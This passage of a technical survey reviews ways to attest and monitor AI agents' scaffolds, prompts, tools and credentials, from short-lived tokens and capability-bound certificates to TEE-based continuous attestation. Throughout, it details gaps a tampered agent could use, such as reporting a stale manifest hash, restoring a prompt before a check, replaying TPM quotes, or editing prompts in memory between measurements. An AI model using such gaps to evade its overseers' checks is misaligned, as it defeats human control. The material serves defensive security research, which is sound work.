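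Part of the scaffold may not be on the machine, and a tool on an outside MCP server can change without any local write. Agents also usually run on ordinary computers and cloud servers, where many programs share a much more complicated memory, so a module of a few dozen logic cells couldn't do the same job. The general idea may still be useful. If an isolated component logged every write to the prompt and settings files, and the agent's attestation included the log, restoring a file before the check would no longer hide the change. The log would miss changes made only in memory, though, and would be only as reliable as the component's isolation.

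### "Checked once and trusted forever"

Stale approvals are a recurring problem in coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on. Rashidi searched for terms such as "sandbox", "access control" and "TOCTOU", confirmed each paper's title, authors and main claim on its abstract page, and sorted the papers into 17 categories by the mechanism they studied. On a second reading, Rashidi identified four design faults behind these mechanisms, including authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

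Five of the 17 categories address this fault. It is a primary concern in three of them: access control (six papers), TOCTOU races (two papers) and the security of skills and plugins (one paper). It is a secondary concern in work on MCP (four papers) and on records of agents' actions (one paper). For example, an agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that needed it, act on a file that has changed since the agent read it, or keep trusting a tool whose description a client checked only when it first found the tool. A user may have to approve a plugin only once.

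The counts show that researchers in several areas have run into the same fault, but they don't measure how common it is in deployed agents. Rashidi assigned the faults to whole categories, so some of the 14 papers in these five categories may not discuss it. Rashidi calls the exercise an interpretation rather than a new empirical finding. The search wasn't exhaustive, and checking a paper's abstract doesn't confirm its results.

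PORTICO, a system covered in the review, gives an agent permissions that expire after a set time and withdraws them as soon as a subtask ends. Rashidi also suggests that checking something again immediately before using it, a defence against TOCTOU races, might work against altered MCP tools. In one paper in the review, three combined defences, including monitoring for changes, reduced the rate of TOCTOU flaws in agents' actions only from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. Those flaws concerned the files and other outside data that an agent checks, so the defences could have a different effect on scaffold tampering.

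### The cost of shorter lifetimes

Shorter credential lifetimes mean more work for the authority. If a company has 10,000 agents and each renews its credential every 30 minutes, the authority receives about 6 requests a second. Five-minute tokens raise this to about 33. If each agent makes 1,000 calls an hour and needs a new token for each one, the rate is nearly 2,800. By default, a SPIRE server accepts at most 500 signing requests of each type per second from one IP address. Requests for five-minute tokens would stay well below that limit, but requests for one-time tokens could exceed it if many agents shared an address.

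When an operator of Defakto's system marks a signing key as tainted, many certificates need replacing at once. To protect the server, the software adds a random delay of up to 60 seconds to the renewals and limits them to 20 a second on each machine. Some of the old certificates therefore stay in use for longer.

Each new credential also adds some delay. Defakto notes that every credential in its system requires a round trip to the central server, so problems on the server soon affect the machines that depend on it. If a round trip took 50 milliseconds, an agent making 1,000 calls an hour would spend 50 seconds of that hour waiting for one-time tokens, but less than a second waiting for five-minute tokens. A token lifetime of a few minutes would probably slow most agents very little.

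Outages are a more serious problem. If the authority is down when a renewal falls due, the agent can keep working only until its current credential expires, which is L − T minutes later. A modified agent can keep working for the same length of time after it fails a check. Unless credentials can be revoked, an operator who shortens this time also shortens how long an unmodified agent can keep working during an outage.

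SPIRE lets operators choose how long an outage their certificates should survive, through a setting called the availability target. The minimum is 24 hours, and the certificate's lifetime must exceed the target by at least 12 hours. The helper then renews a certificate when its remaining life falls to the target. A company that wanted to survive a 24-hour outage would therefore need certificates that last at least 36 hours:

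| Credential | Lifetime (L) | Renewal interval (T) | Mean gap | Mean exposure | Outage it can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic JWT sample token, renewed on expiry | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | None |
| SPIRE certificate, default settings | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| SPIRE certificate, 24-hour availability target | 36 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 24 hours |

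The gaps in the table assume a full check at every renewal, which SPIRE may not perform. After repeated failures, SPIRE's helper may also wait up to four minutes before it tries the server again, so recovery can take a little longer than the outage. This hardly matters for a one-hour certificate, but a five-minute certificate renewed at half its lifetime has only 2.5 minutes left when renewal is due and could expire during the wait.

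SPIRE's administrators can set a separate certificate lifetime for each registered identity, so an agent that submits code could have a five-minute certificate and one that only reads documentation could have a much longer one. Fast revocation would also let a company use long-lived certificates to keep agents working through outages and still cut off a modified agent, but services would need a dependable way to learn of revocations. If they accepted certificates whenever the revocation system was down, an attacker who could block that system could keep using a revoked certificate until it expired.

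## Checking the scaffold at every request

A service can also compare the repair agent's scaffold with the approved version each time the agent makes a call, and refuse the call if the two differ. If the agent makes 1,000 evenly spaced calls an hour, they come 3.6 seconds apart. A modification made at a random moment then has a mean detection gap of 1.8 seconds, compared with 15 minutes when an authority checks at half-hourly renewals. Exposure also shrinks, because the service refuses the first call after the modification, even if the agent's token has most of its lifetime left.

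Checking the scaffold at every request eases the conflict between limiting exposure and surviving outages. Because a valid token alone no longer grants access, an operator can issue tokens that last a day and still cut off a modified agent at its next call. Whatever the agent does on its own machine between calls remains unchecked, as it does when the authority checks only at issuance.

### Capability-bound certificates

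An ordinary certificate ties a name to a public key. Zhou proposes a *capability-bound certificate*, which also ties them to what the agent can do. It contains the agent's identity and public key, its model, hashes of its tools, limits such as a maximum call rate, and the certificate's start and expiry dates. The tool hashes come from the *skills manifest*, a list of everything the agent can call.

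The software measures the manifest by sorting it, converting it to a standard binary format and computing a SHA-256 hash. Sorting prevents false alarms when only the order of the tools changes. Let H(t) be the hash of the manifest at time t, and C the hash in the certificate. A service may grant access at time t only if H(t) = C. If someone gives the repair agent a fourth tool for sending email, H(t) no longer equals C, and the agent loses access until an issuer signs a new certificate.

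Zhou's rule permanently denies access once the two hashes have differed, so putting the old manifest back shouldn't restore access. A service can enforce this only if a request arrives while the manifest is altered and the service records the mismatch.

Zhou's figures changed between versions of the paper, and those given here come from the latest. For a call to an MCP tool, the checking software first parses the request, which takes 0.02 milliseconds, and then goes through four phases:

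1. It verifies the signature on the agent's certificate and on the certificates above it, up to a root that the company trusts (0.097 milliseconds).
2. It compares the manifest's hash with the certified one (under 0.001 milliseconds).
3. It validates the agent's access token, which works only for that agent (0.05 milliseconds).
4. It adds a signed record of the call to a log (0.448 milliseconds).

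The total is about 0.62 milliseconds, while a typical MCP call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Computing the hash adds about 5 microseconds for 10 tools and 52 microseconds for 100 tools. The first phase also covers delegation. An agent that starts a helper agent can sign the helper's certificate itself, but the helper's permissions can't be broader than the agent's.

Because the certificate carries the reference value, a service can check an agent without contacting the authority. A small demonstration proxy that Zhou wrote in Python handled 8,195 checked calls a second, about three times as many as the company with 10,000 agents would need.

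Each approved change requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for a deployment with ten tools updated weekly. An issuer can reduce this number by certifying a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. But a supplier could then slip malicious code into version 2.4 without needing new approval.

Zhou tested the scheme on a research assistant made of five agents that used real Claude models. It detected all seven attacks in the test. The certificate checks caught five of them:

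- an added tool
- a tool with altered code
- a cheaper model in place of the certified one
- an agent without a valid certificate chain
- a delegation that went too deep

The log exposed an edited record, but replaying the model's output was the only check that caught an agent that had made its output up. The 90 clean runs, which included 630 tool calls, produced no false alarms. The certificate has no field for the system prompt, so a line added to the prompt to permit changes to the login code would have passed.

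Whether a mismatch blocks a call depends on the configuration. The a2auth package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has the same name as Zhou's prototype. The package checks an agent's capabilities before every call, but by default it logs a warning when a check fails and lets the call go ahead. An operator has to change a setting to block the call.

### Who supplies the current manifest

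In Zhou's scheme the agent computes the manifest hash, H(t), so a modified agent can hash a saved copy of the approved manifest, much as an altered library can send the registered checksum in Agentic JWT. Zhou proves that a changed manifest loses access, assuming nobody can find two manifests with the same hash. The proof applies to the agent's actual manifest, so it doesn't cover an agent that hashes an old copy. None of the seven attacks in the test involved a false manifest either.

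Similarly, Zhou acknowledges that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run a different model and still pass every cryptographic check. The certificate check caught the cheaper model in the test, presumably because the agent's software reported the model's name truthfully.

A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers could compile the manifest itself, because the servers' tool lists pass through it. However, it would miss the system prompt and the file reader built into the repair agent.

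The tool's provider can also supply part of the manifest. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that find and hire one another, the operator of an outside tool signs a manifest that names one agent and gives it permission to use the tool. Another agent can't use a copy, because the name wouldn't match. The permissions the tool requires must also fall within the limits already set for the agent. The agent presents these manifests when it registers, and anyone who deals with the agent can verify them.

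An intruder who controlled the agent couldn't forge such a manifest, so connecting the repair agent to a new outside service would require that service's signature. But the signatures show which tools the agent has permission to use, and these may differ from the tools it is running. If the intruder added a local script, no provider would need to sign it, and the agent could leave it out of its registration.

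### Signed records for MCP tools

A tool can also change without the agent detecting it, as in the rug-pull attack. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) propose that an agent's software check each MCP tool before every call. They cite a survey of 177,000 MCP tools in which the share that can modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

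In their design, called MCPShield, the server that provides a tool publishes a signed *tool attestation record* with these parts:

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Definition hash | A hash of the tool's definition: its name, description and input format | Reveals a change in the text that the model reads |
| Version | The tool's version number | Lets the agent's software refuse an older version |
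| Timestamp | A time supplied by the server | Could be used to reject old records |
| Dependency hash | A hash of the tool's tree of software dependencies | Reveals a changed library |
| Signature | The server's signature over all of the above | Shows that the record came from the server |

Before each call, the agent's software verifies the signature with the server's public key. It hashes the tool's current definition and compares the result with the hash the user approved. It then confirms that the version number hasn't gone down and that the dependency hash is on a list of known-good values. None of these steps uses the timestamp.

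If the supplier of the repair agent's test runner changed the tool's description and signed a new record, the signature would be valid, but comparing the new hash with the approved one would reveal the change. The agent's software can hash the definition it received, which is the text the model is about to read, so it doesn't have to rely on the server's account of that definition.

Like the version check for signed skills, this one guards against rollback attacks. It is needed because the hash of a flawed older release could still be on the approved list. A malicious server could get around the check by giving the old definition a new version number and signing it again. To prevent that, the agent's software would have to delete the old hash from its list whenever the user approved a new release. None of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared tests for rollback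 attacks.

MCPShield also logs every attestation record. Acharya and Gupta compare this log to certificate transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates that someone else obtained in their name. If many users shared such a log, a supplier who sent one customer a different definition would leave evidence that others could find.

Most of a tool's code runs on the server, where the agent can't measure it. As Acharya and Gupta note, a supplier could change what the tool does without changing its description. The dependency hash is meant to help, but it comes from the server, so a dishonest supplier could keep reporting the old one. The scheme also protects only the agent from its tools, not others from the agent, because an intruder who controlled the agent's software could remove the checks.

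Acharya and Gupta estimate that the checks would take less than 2 milliseconds per call, including about 0.5 milliseconds to verify the signature. They have not implemented the design, so there are no test results.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports a larger test of attestation on agents under attack. ATI is a set of checks for agents that work across organizations. It verifies the caller's key, then its certificate, and then whether an agent's model, tools and system prompt match the approved ones. Finally, it applies policy rules to each tool call that reads or writes data. For example, a rule may let an agent read another organization's records but not change them.

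The test simulated eight organizations, each with the same five agents: an admissions office, a financial aid office, a registrar, an adviser and a liaison that handled outside requests. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks involving two of the organizations, worded each in five ways, and ran every wording three times on each of five models, giving 75 trials per attack. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trial, a majority vote of five judge models determined whether the attack had been stopped.

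Nguyen and Husain added the checks one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack was stopped:

| Attack | No checks | Key and certificate checks | Attestation added | Policy rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent is told to leak another office's data | 44 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Staff member asks for a bulk export | 96 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
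| Impersonator presents a false certificate | 53 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone resubmits a processed transfer | 15 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection in advising notes | 51 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Model replacement | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool tampering | 79 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| One organization tells another to change its records | 15 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Compromised partner sends a hidden payload | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
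| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from the wrong organization's authority | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt tampering | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| All attacks | 43 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Attestation raised the overall rate from 61% to 76%, and nearly all of the increase came from the three attacks that modify an agent. For these, the rate rose to 100%, from 0% for model replacement, 27% for prompt tampering and 81% for tool tampering. Without attestation, an attack failed only if the model happened to refuse. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced the approved model, there was nothing to refuse, so it did the work it was given.

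The 19-point improvement for tool tampering is probably real, because the check is ordinary code that doesn't depend on a model's choices, and it blocked every trial. Judged by size alone, the rise could be noise, since some attacks that no layer targeted also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise.

Prompt injection stayed near 52% throughout, as expected, because the attack leaves the scaffold unchanged. That figure is an average across five models, two of which never resisted the injection, while another resisted it in 93% of its trials. Most of the five are small models from 2024, so current models might refuse more of the attacks in the first column. The attestation results should hold for any model, because the check runs before the model does.

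The scoring has some weaknesses. Nguyen and Husain ran the prompt-tampering and the last two certificate attacks only with no checks and with the layer meant to stop them, and inferred the other results. On the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the overall rate rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

The checks didn't interfere with ordinary tasks. The agents completed 91% of them without any checks and 92% with all the checks, over 90 trials each. Checking a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Verifying the key and certificate took 151 microseconds, and the policy rules and log took 24.

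Attestation took only 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to hash the system prompt. Zhou reports 52 microseconds for hashing a list of 100 tools, so hashing a long prompt would probably add tens of microseconds, which is still short compared with a model call.

### Limits of the ATI checks

ATI measures an agent just before it calls its model, which is a good time to check a prompt because the prompt takes effect when the scaffold sends it to the model, before the tool call. If a service checked the agent only at the tool call, a modified loop could send an altered prompt, restore the approved one, and then make the call with a matching measurement.

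The simulation attests only the first agent that a request reaches. If the liaison passes the request to the registrar or to another organization, nobody attests the agents further along. An intruder who modified the registrar's prompt could therefore wait for requests to arrive through the liaison. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment should attest the receiving agent at each step.

The tool check is also weaker than the 100% suggests. It covers one tool, a web search, which it identifies by module and function name. The poisoned version in the experiment evidently had a different name. If someone rewrote the code inside the approved function, both names would stay the same and the tool would pass, whereas hashing the code would catch the change.

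Everything in the simulation ran in one process, including the monitor and the agents it measured, so the monitor has the same weakness as Goswami's library. Nguyen and Husain accept that ATI can't guarantee anything against an attacker who controls the host, and suggest hardware-backed attestation, which they haven't built.

The released software works differently from the tested version. In the experiment, an organization attested its own agent before that agent answered a request. In the released package, the receiving organization checks the calling agent instead. The caller's organization puts the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organization compares the two.

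This is closer to what a service like the code repository needs, because the service could use it to check someone else's agent. But the agent's host writes the report, so a compromised host can sign a false one. The agent's own organization also chooses the reference values, so a match shows that the agent is running what its owner approved, however permissive that is. Nguyen and Husain haven't tested this arrangement against the attacks, so the experiment's results don't apply directly to it.

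### Credentials for a single operation

Some designers avoid the problem of a dishonest agent by never giving it a useful credential. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a *broker* for agents that manage cloud systems. This separate service holds the power to make changes and obtains a new credential for each approved operation.

In their example, an agent wants to open port 443 on a firewall so that a range of internal addresses can reach a new service. The agent sends this proposal to an admission gate, which compares it with the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate for that one change. The agent then asks the broker to carry it out. The broker checks that:

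- the signature is valid and the certificate hasn't expired
- the request matches the certified operation, target and parameters
- the company hasn't changed its policy or revoked outstanding certificates since the gate signed this one
- the firewall and its network are still in much the same state as when the gate approved the change
- nobody has used the certificate before
- the cloud platform, or the broker's own proxy, can enforce every limit in the certificate

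If all these conditions hold, the broker marks the certificate as used, obtains a short-lived credential limited to the approved change, and makes the change. The proxy reads each request and blocks any that goes beyond what the certificate allows. This check is needed because a cloud provider's permission system may be able to limit a credential to one firewall but not to one port.

The credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud. Amazon allows no shorter lifetime than 900 seconds, which is three times that of the sample token in Agentic JWT. He and Yu argue that the credentials' narrow permissions limit what a thief could do with one before it expires.

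The broker checks for revocations every five seconds. If it can't reach the revocation service, its stored copy of the revocations expires after another five seconds, and the broker then refuses all further operations. An attacker therefore can't keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the revocation service, but an outage of that service also stops legitimate changes.

He and Yu require that no agent hold a standing credential that can change production systems, and that those systems reject changes from anyone except the broker and the sessions it creates. Agents must also have no access to emergency accounts for human staff. A forgotten API key in the repair agent's settings file would let a modified agent bypass the broker. The company must also trust the admission gate, the broker, the revocation service and the cloud provider's identity system, so an intruder who took over the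 broker could do more damage than one who took over an agent.

He and Yu treat the agent as untrustworthy from the start. The broker compares past and present states of the firewall and similar targets, but it never measures the agent's scaffold. A modified agent can keep making proposals indefinitely, and the company may notice only if the agent starts proposing things that the gate rejects. The agent can also keep reading whatever it has permission to read, because the broker controls only changes.

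How much protection this gives depends on how well the gate can judge an operation. A policy can cover the few parameters involved in opening a port. But the repair agent's main operation is submitting code changes, and if a change already contained a backdoor when the gate approved it, the certificate would still match.

A broker could check the scaffold too. *Erik P independent response*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes an enforcement point between agents and outside tools that issues a short-lived token for each high-impact request, but only if the agent's model, scaffold, tool manifest and settings match an approved fingerprint. This would combine a broker's narrow permissions with a detection gap of one request. But the enforcement point sits outside the agent's runtime, so it would still need trustworthy evidence of what is running inside.

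## Repeated measurement from protected hardware

In both Goswami's and Zhou's designs, a tampered scaffold can report the old, correct hash. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor or the system that manages the machine takes the measurement, and the software being measured can't interfere.

### How hardware signs a measurement

Suppose the repair agent runs in a TEE on a rented cloud server. The company that owns the agent can check it like this:

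1. As the server loads the agent's program into the TEE, the hardware hashes the program and stores the hash where the program can't change it.
2. The company sends a nonce.
3. The program passes the nonce to the hardware and requests an attestation report.
4. The hardware puts the nonce and the stored hash into a report and signs it with a key that the program can't read.
5. The company checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker or cloud provider, checks the nonce, and compares the hash with its reference value.

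If an intruder had altered the loop code before the program loaded, the report would contain the hash of the altered code. The modified program could choose the extra data in the report, but not the hash.

That extra data can also prevent anyone from later attaching the report to a different answer. In Jin, Duan and colleagues' *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the program does this by adding a hash of the user's input and its own response.

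A dishonest host might still try a relay attack, in which it forwards the company's nonce to a clean TEE, returns the genuine report, and lets a modified agent handle the traffic. Spina and colleagues therefore require the report to include a commitment to the public key of the encrypted connection, so the company can confirm that it is talking to the machine it checked. In most real deployments, however, a load balancer or similar device decrypts the traffic on the way, so the company sees that device's key and the check fails.

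A TEE also protects only against attackers outside it, such as the cloud provider's administrators or another customer on the same server. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the repair agent is already inside the TEE. The TEE needs further internal divisions to keep that intruder away from the measuring software.

### The gap after start-up

The hardware measures the program when it loads, and requesting a report with a fresh nonce doesn't update that measurement. If the repair agent started on Monday and someone changed its prompt in memory on Tuesday, a report requested on Friday would combine Friday's nonce with Monday's hash. Spina and colleagues note that software which passes its start-up check could later load unauthorised code, have its operating system attacked or start leaking data, and that a start-up measurement wouldn't show any of this.

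Restarting the agent regularly would limit how long a change in memory could last. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) reports a boot time of about 18 seconds for a *confidential virtual machine*, a TEE that contains a whole operating system. A restart every half hour would therefore take about 1% of the agent's time. But it would interrupt long tasks, and it would erase a change in memory without revealing it.

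### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

The alternative is to keep measuring while the agent runs. Spina and colleagues, from the US non-profit MITRE and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, set out a design for this in version 0.9.6 of their framework, a draft for public review from May 2026. It applies to any software in a TEE and divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
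|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with approved firmware? | Signed hardware report, firmware versions | PASS, FAIL |
| 2. Image | Is the loaded software the approved software? | Hashes of container images, signatures, a log of programs loaded at boot | PASS, FAIL |
| 3. Runtime | Has the system stayed intact, and is it behaving as expected? | Kernel tables, new processes, network connections | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |

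A FAIL in any layer produces an overall FAIL, and the company withdraws the machine's access. An ALERT without a FAIL notifies the company but leaves access in place. Operators can use ALERT while they learn what normal behaviour looks like, but if they never move to enforcement, a modified agent keeps its access.

Layer 3 starts with the kernel, the core of the operating system, because other measurements depend on it. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel looks up the code for that request in a table. An attacker who changed the table could show the approved prompt to the measuring software and a different one to the agent. The framework therefore compares a hash of the table with its value at boot, and checks the list of loaded kernel modules against an approved list. Neither check detects an attacker who redirects kernel functions through Linux's debugging features, which leave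 the table unchanged. An implementer must either disclose this gap or check which of these redirections are active.

The rest of layer 3 covers processes. It logs the programs and libraries loaded since boot, each new process, and each attempt to connect to another machine. These logs help detect transient tampering. If an intruder ran an unapproved program for ten seconds and deleted it, the log entry would still be there at the next check, whereas a kernel table restored before the check would match again.

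A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with the reference values. Most attestation systems do this on another machine, but Spina and colleagues put the appraiser inside the TEE or next to it and send out only its signed verdict. This keeps details private and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network. The appraiser can run in a container beside the agent or at a higher hardware privilege level. The higher level seems much safer, since a container shares its kernel with the agent, and an intruder who took over that kernel could probably alter the appraiser too.

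The framework also limits what a dishonest insider can approve. The platform's vendor sets the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer can't override them. But the customer sets the reference values for its own application, so an insider there could still approve a modified prompt.

### How often to measure

Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds for layer 3. Operators can change the interval but must publish it so that others can judge how old a verdict might be. At the default setting, the mean detection gap is 30 seconds for a change that layer 3 can detect.

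If a machine stops reporting, the system declares a FAIL after two intervals, or 120 seconds, at the recommended setting. An intruder who stopped the measuring software just after a report would therefore have a minute longer before a FAIL than one who let the next measurement run. The company can also request an immediate measurement, for example after a security alert.

The framework can control credentials through SPIRE. A machine in a PASS state can receive or renew a credential, but a machine in a FAIL state can't. The operator should revoke the failed machine's existing credentials or let them expire. Each operator decides how to handle machines in an ALERT state.

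Spina and colleagues suggest limiting credential lifetimes to two to three measurement intervals, which is two to three minutes by default. The latest verdict may be almost a minute old when the agent renews its credential. An agent modified just after one measurement could therefore obtain a new three-minute credential just before the next. Without revocation, it could hold valid credentials for up to four minutes after the modification. Measuring the agent at every renewal would cut this to three minutes.

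### The lying publisher

A component called the publisher sends the verdicts to the company. An attacker who took it over could withhold a FAIL, resend an old PASS or alter a verdict. Spina and colleagues call this the "lying publisher" problem and propose several defences. Each message has a number, and the company's systems reject any message whose number isn't higher than the last one's. The systems also treat prolonged silence as a failure. The publisher can't forge the underlying evidence because it doesn't have the TEE's signing keys.

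Verdicts also go into a public log that nobody can edit, where the company can compare them with the messages it received. This helps only if the appraiser writes to the log directly, because a compromised publisher could otherwise put the same false verdict in both the log and its messages. The framework doesn't specify who writes to the log. The publisher also signs messages with its own key, so the company's systems need to check the TEE's signature as well as the publisher's.

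A compromised appraiser would be worse, because it could sign false PASS verdicts. The framework recommends hashing the appraiser's own policy and including the hash in layer 2.

### Prompts and other AI components

For AI systems, Spina and colleagues put system prompts, content filters and safety policies in layer 2. Linux hashes these files when the software loads them. Keeping them separate from the program code lets a defender see which one changed. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at boot, so the operator encrypts them in a form that won't decrypt correctly if anyone has altered it. The operator also signs a list of the data sources the system may query, and layer 3 compares the system's network connections with that list.

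The 60-second cycle gives a prompt limited protection, because layer 2 evidence comes from boot and from events such as starting a container. If someone edits the repair agent's prompt in memory, no kernel table changes and no new program starts. The framework excludes attacks like this, which change only data. Its example is changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator.

The modified prompt might cause the agent to do something that layer 3 does detect, such as connecting to an unapproved server. But if the prompt only permitted changes to the login code, the agent could submit them over its usual connection to the repository, and every verdict could remain PASS. An operator could add a check that reads the prompt from the agent's memory in each cycle, but would need to specify where the scaffold keeps the prompt and which edits are legitimate.

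Linux's log may also miss some scaffold code, because many agents run in Python or JavaScript, which can load or generate code while running. The AI controls have no separate entry for tool descriptions. The framework has no reference implementation yet, so its detection rate and running costs are unknown.

### What three agent systems measure

Some researchers have built TEE systems specifically for agents. Omega, from Bodea and colleagues, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Proof-of-Guardrail, from Jin and colleagues, lets a developer prove that an agent's answers went through a particular safety filter. Wang and Tian (2026) protect the gateway that passes requests from an application to model providers (*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*).

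| System | What it measures | When | What it leaves unmeasured | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Platform, graphics processor, agent code, model, policies, input and output | Most components once, then the input, user policy and result of each request | Changes to a component after its first measurement | 8.3 s for the platform, 15.6 s for the model, 1.6 s for the agent, about 0.2 s for input and output |
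| Proof-of-Guardrail | The safety filter and the program around it | At launch, with a newly signed report for each input | The agent's prompt and settings | About 0.1 s per report, with responses and filter checks 25–38% slower |
| Evidence-bound gateway | The program that handles requests and credentials | At launch, with a newly signed report for each session | The agent that uses the gateway | About 5 ms to verify a report and 4 ms to set up a session |

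#### Omega

Omega covers more of the scaffold than the other systems do. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and the agents run at the lowest. The orchestrator, which launches the agents and controls their access to tools, runs in between, so a compromised agent shouldn't be able to alter it.

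When a user first connects, Omega returns a signed report on the platform and the graphics processor. The first time an application runs, Omega measures its code, model and policies and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and combines these measurements with the stored ones and a new nonce.

Storing measurements saves time, but changes made after start-up can again go undetected. If an intruder changed the repair agent's code in memory after its first request, later reports would still contain the original measurement. Bodea and colleagues state that they don't try to defend against components compromised after Omega has validated them.

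Repeating all the measurements every minute would take about 25 seconds each time, which is impractical. Remeasuring only the agent would take less than two seconds, but Omega would have to measure the agent's memory as well as its stored image.

Omega also limits what a modified agent can do. The orchestrator checks every tool call and every message to another agent against a policy that the agent can't edit. A policy could allow the repair agent to use only its three tools, so an intruder who added an email tool to its scaffold still couldn't send email.

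The team used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. The proof shows that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works. The prototype doesn't yet implement the privilege levels, and the team also ran its performance tests without the measured boot process. The team estimates that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to running time. Each step of an agent's task took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, not counting the time for measurements.

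#### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues address a narrower problem. A developer offers an agent online and claims that it uses a certain safety filter, or guardrail. Users can't check this, and the developer doesn't want to reveal the agent's prompt. In their design, the developer puts the guardrail in a public program, which the TEE measures at launch. The program then loads the private agent and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.

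In simulated attacks, verification caught a modified guardrail in all 10 attempts, along with all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered responses. But each new report repeats the measurement taken at launch, and no report covers the repair agent. The reports would therefore remain valid even if someone changed the agent's prompt.

The agent is left out deliberately because the developer wants to keep it private. But the public program could hash the agent when loading it and include the hash in the report. A user could then detect a change to the agent without learning its prompt.

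An unmeasured agent could also attack the guardrail from inside the TEE, for example by running commands there. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other text that can't execute. This would suit a chatbot but not a repair agent, which has to run code to test it.

#### Evidence-bound gateways

A gateway can tamper with an agent's work without changing the agent's scaffold. It handles each request and response, so it can switch to a cheaper model or alter a tool call on its way back to the agent. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 commodity gateways that found malicious code inserted into tool calls.

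Their design protects the gateway's credentials as well as its traffic. A credential's owner first verifies a report on the program in the TEE, which includes a public key that the program generated there. The owner then encrypts the credential with that key, so only the program can decrypt it. The gateway's ordinary servers forward the encrypted credential but can't read it.

The program keeps its keys and credentials in memory only. After a restart it has new keys and no credentials, so the owner has to verify it again before sending them. An attacker who replaced the program with a modified version couldn't recover the old credentials from disk. But if the attacker changed the program in memory without restarting it, the modified program would still have them. Wang and Tian also note that taking an old instance out of service doesn't erase its credentials, so the provider has to revoke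 any that must stop working.

The paper's method for updating settings could be useful for scaffolds. The TEE measures only the program that interprets the rules. The approved models, fallback options and prices arrive later as authenticated messages, so the operator can update them without changing the measurement. A scaffold could load its tool list in the same way and refuse any list without a valid signature.

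In tests on an Apple computer, the protected gateway added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when it handled one request at a time. Its peak throughput was 79% of an unprotected gateway's. Neither figure includes the TEE's overhead. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, which typically took more than three seconds each, so a few milliseconds of checking would make little difference to users.

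### A verifier that ignored the nonce

All these systems depend on the verifier checking the evidence properly. Sokolov's *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026) describes a fault in Veraison, an open-source verifier that others can use as a model for their own.

The fault affects evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in registers. Software can change a register only by adding a measurement *m*. The chip replaces the old value with H(old value ‖ *m*), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two inputs, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs a digest of the registers together with the nonce, producing a *quote*.

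Veraison's scheme for these quotes checked the signature and the register values but never compared the quote's nonce with the one it had sent. It also copied its own nonce into the result, so the check appeared to have taken place. An attacker who recorded one good quote could resend it at any later time and get a favourable verdict. If the repair agent's verifier had this fault, an intruder could record a quote before tampering and replay it every minute, so measuring more often wouldn't help.

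Sokolov demonstrated the replay with a software emulation of a TPM. Sokolov also read the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme and found the same omission. The three schemes Sokolov examined for other hardware did check the nonce.

The fix consists of one line of code that makes the quote's nonce available to the verifier's policy, and a short policy rule that compares it with the expected nonce. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed when Sokolov replayed it in a new one.

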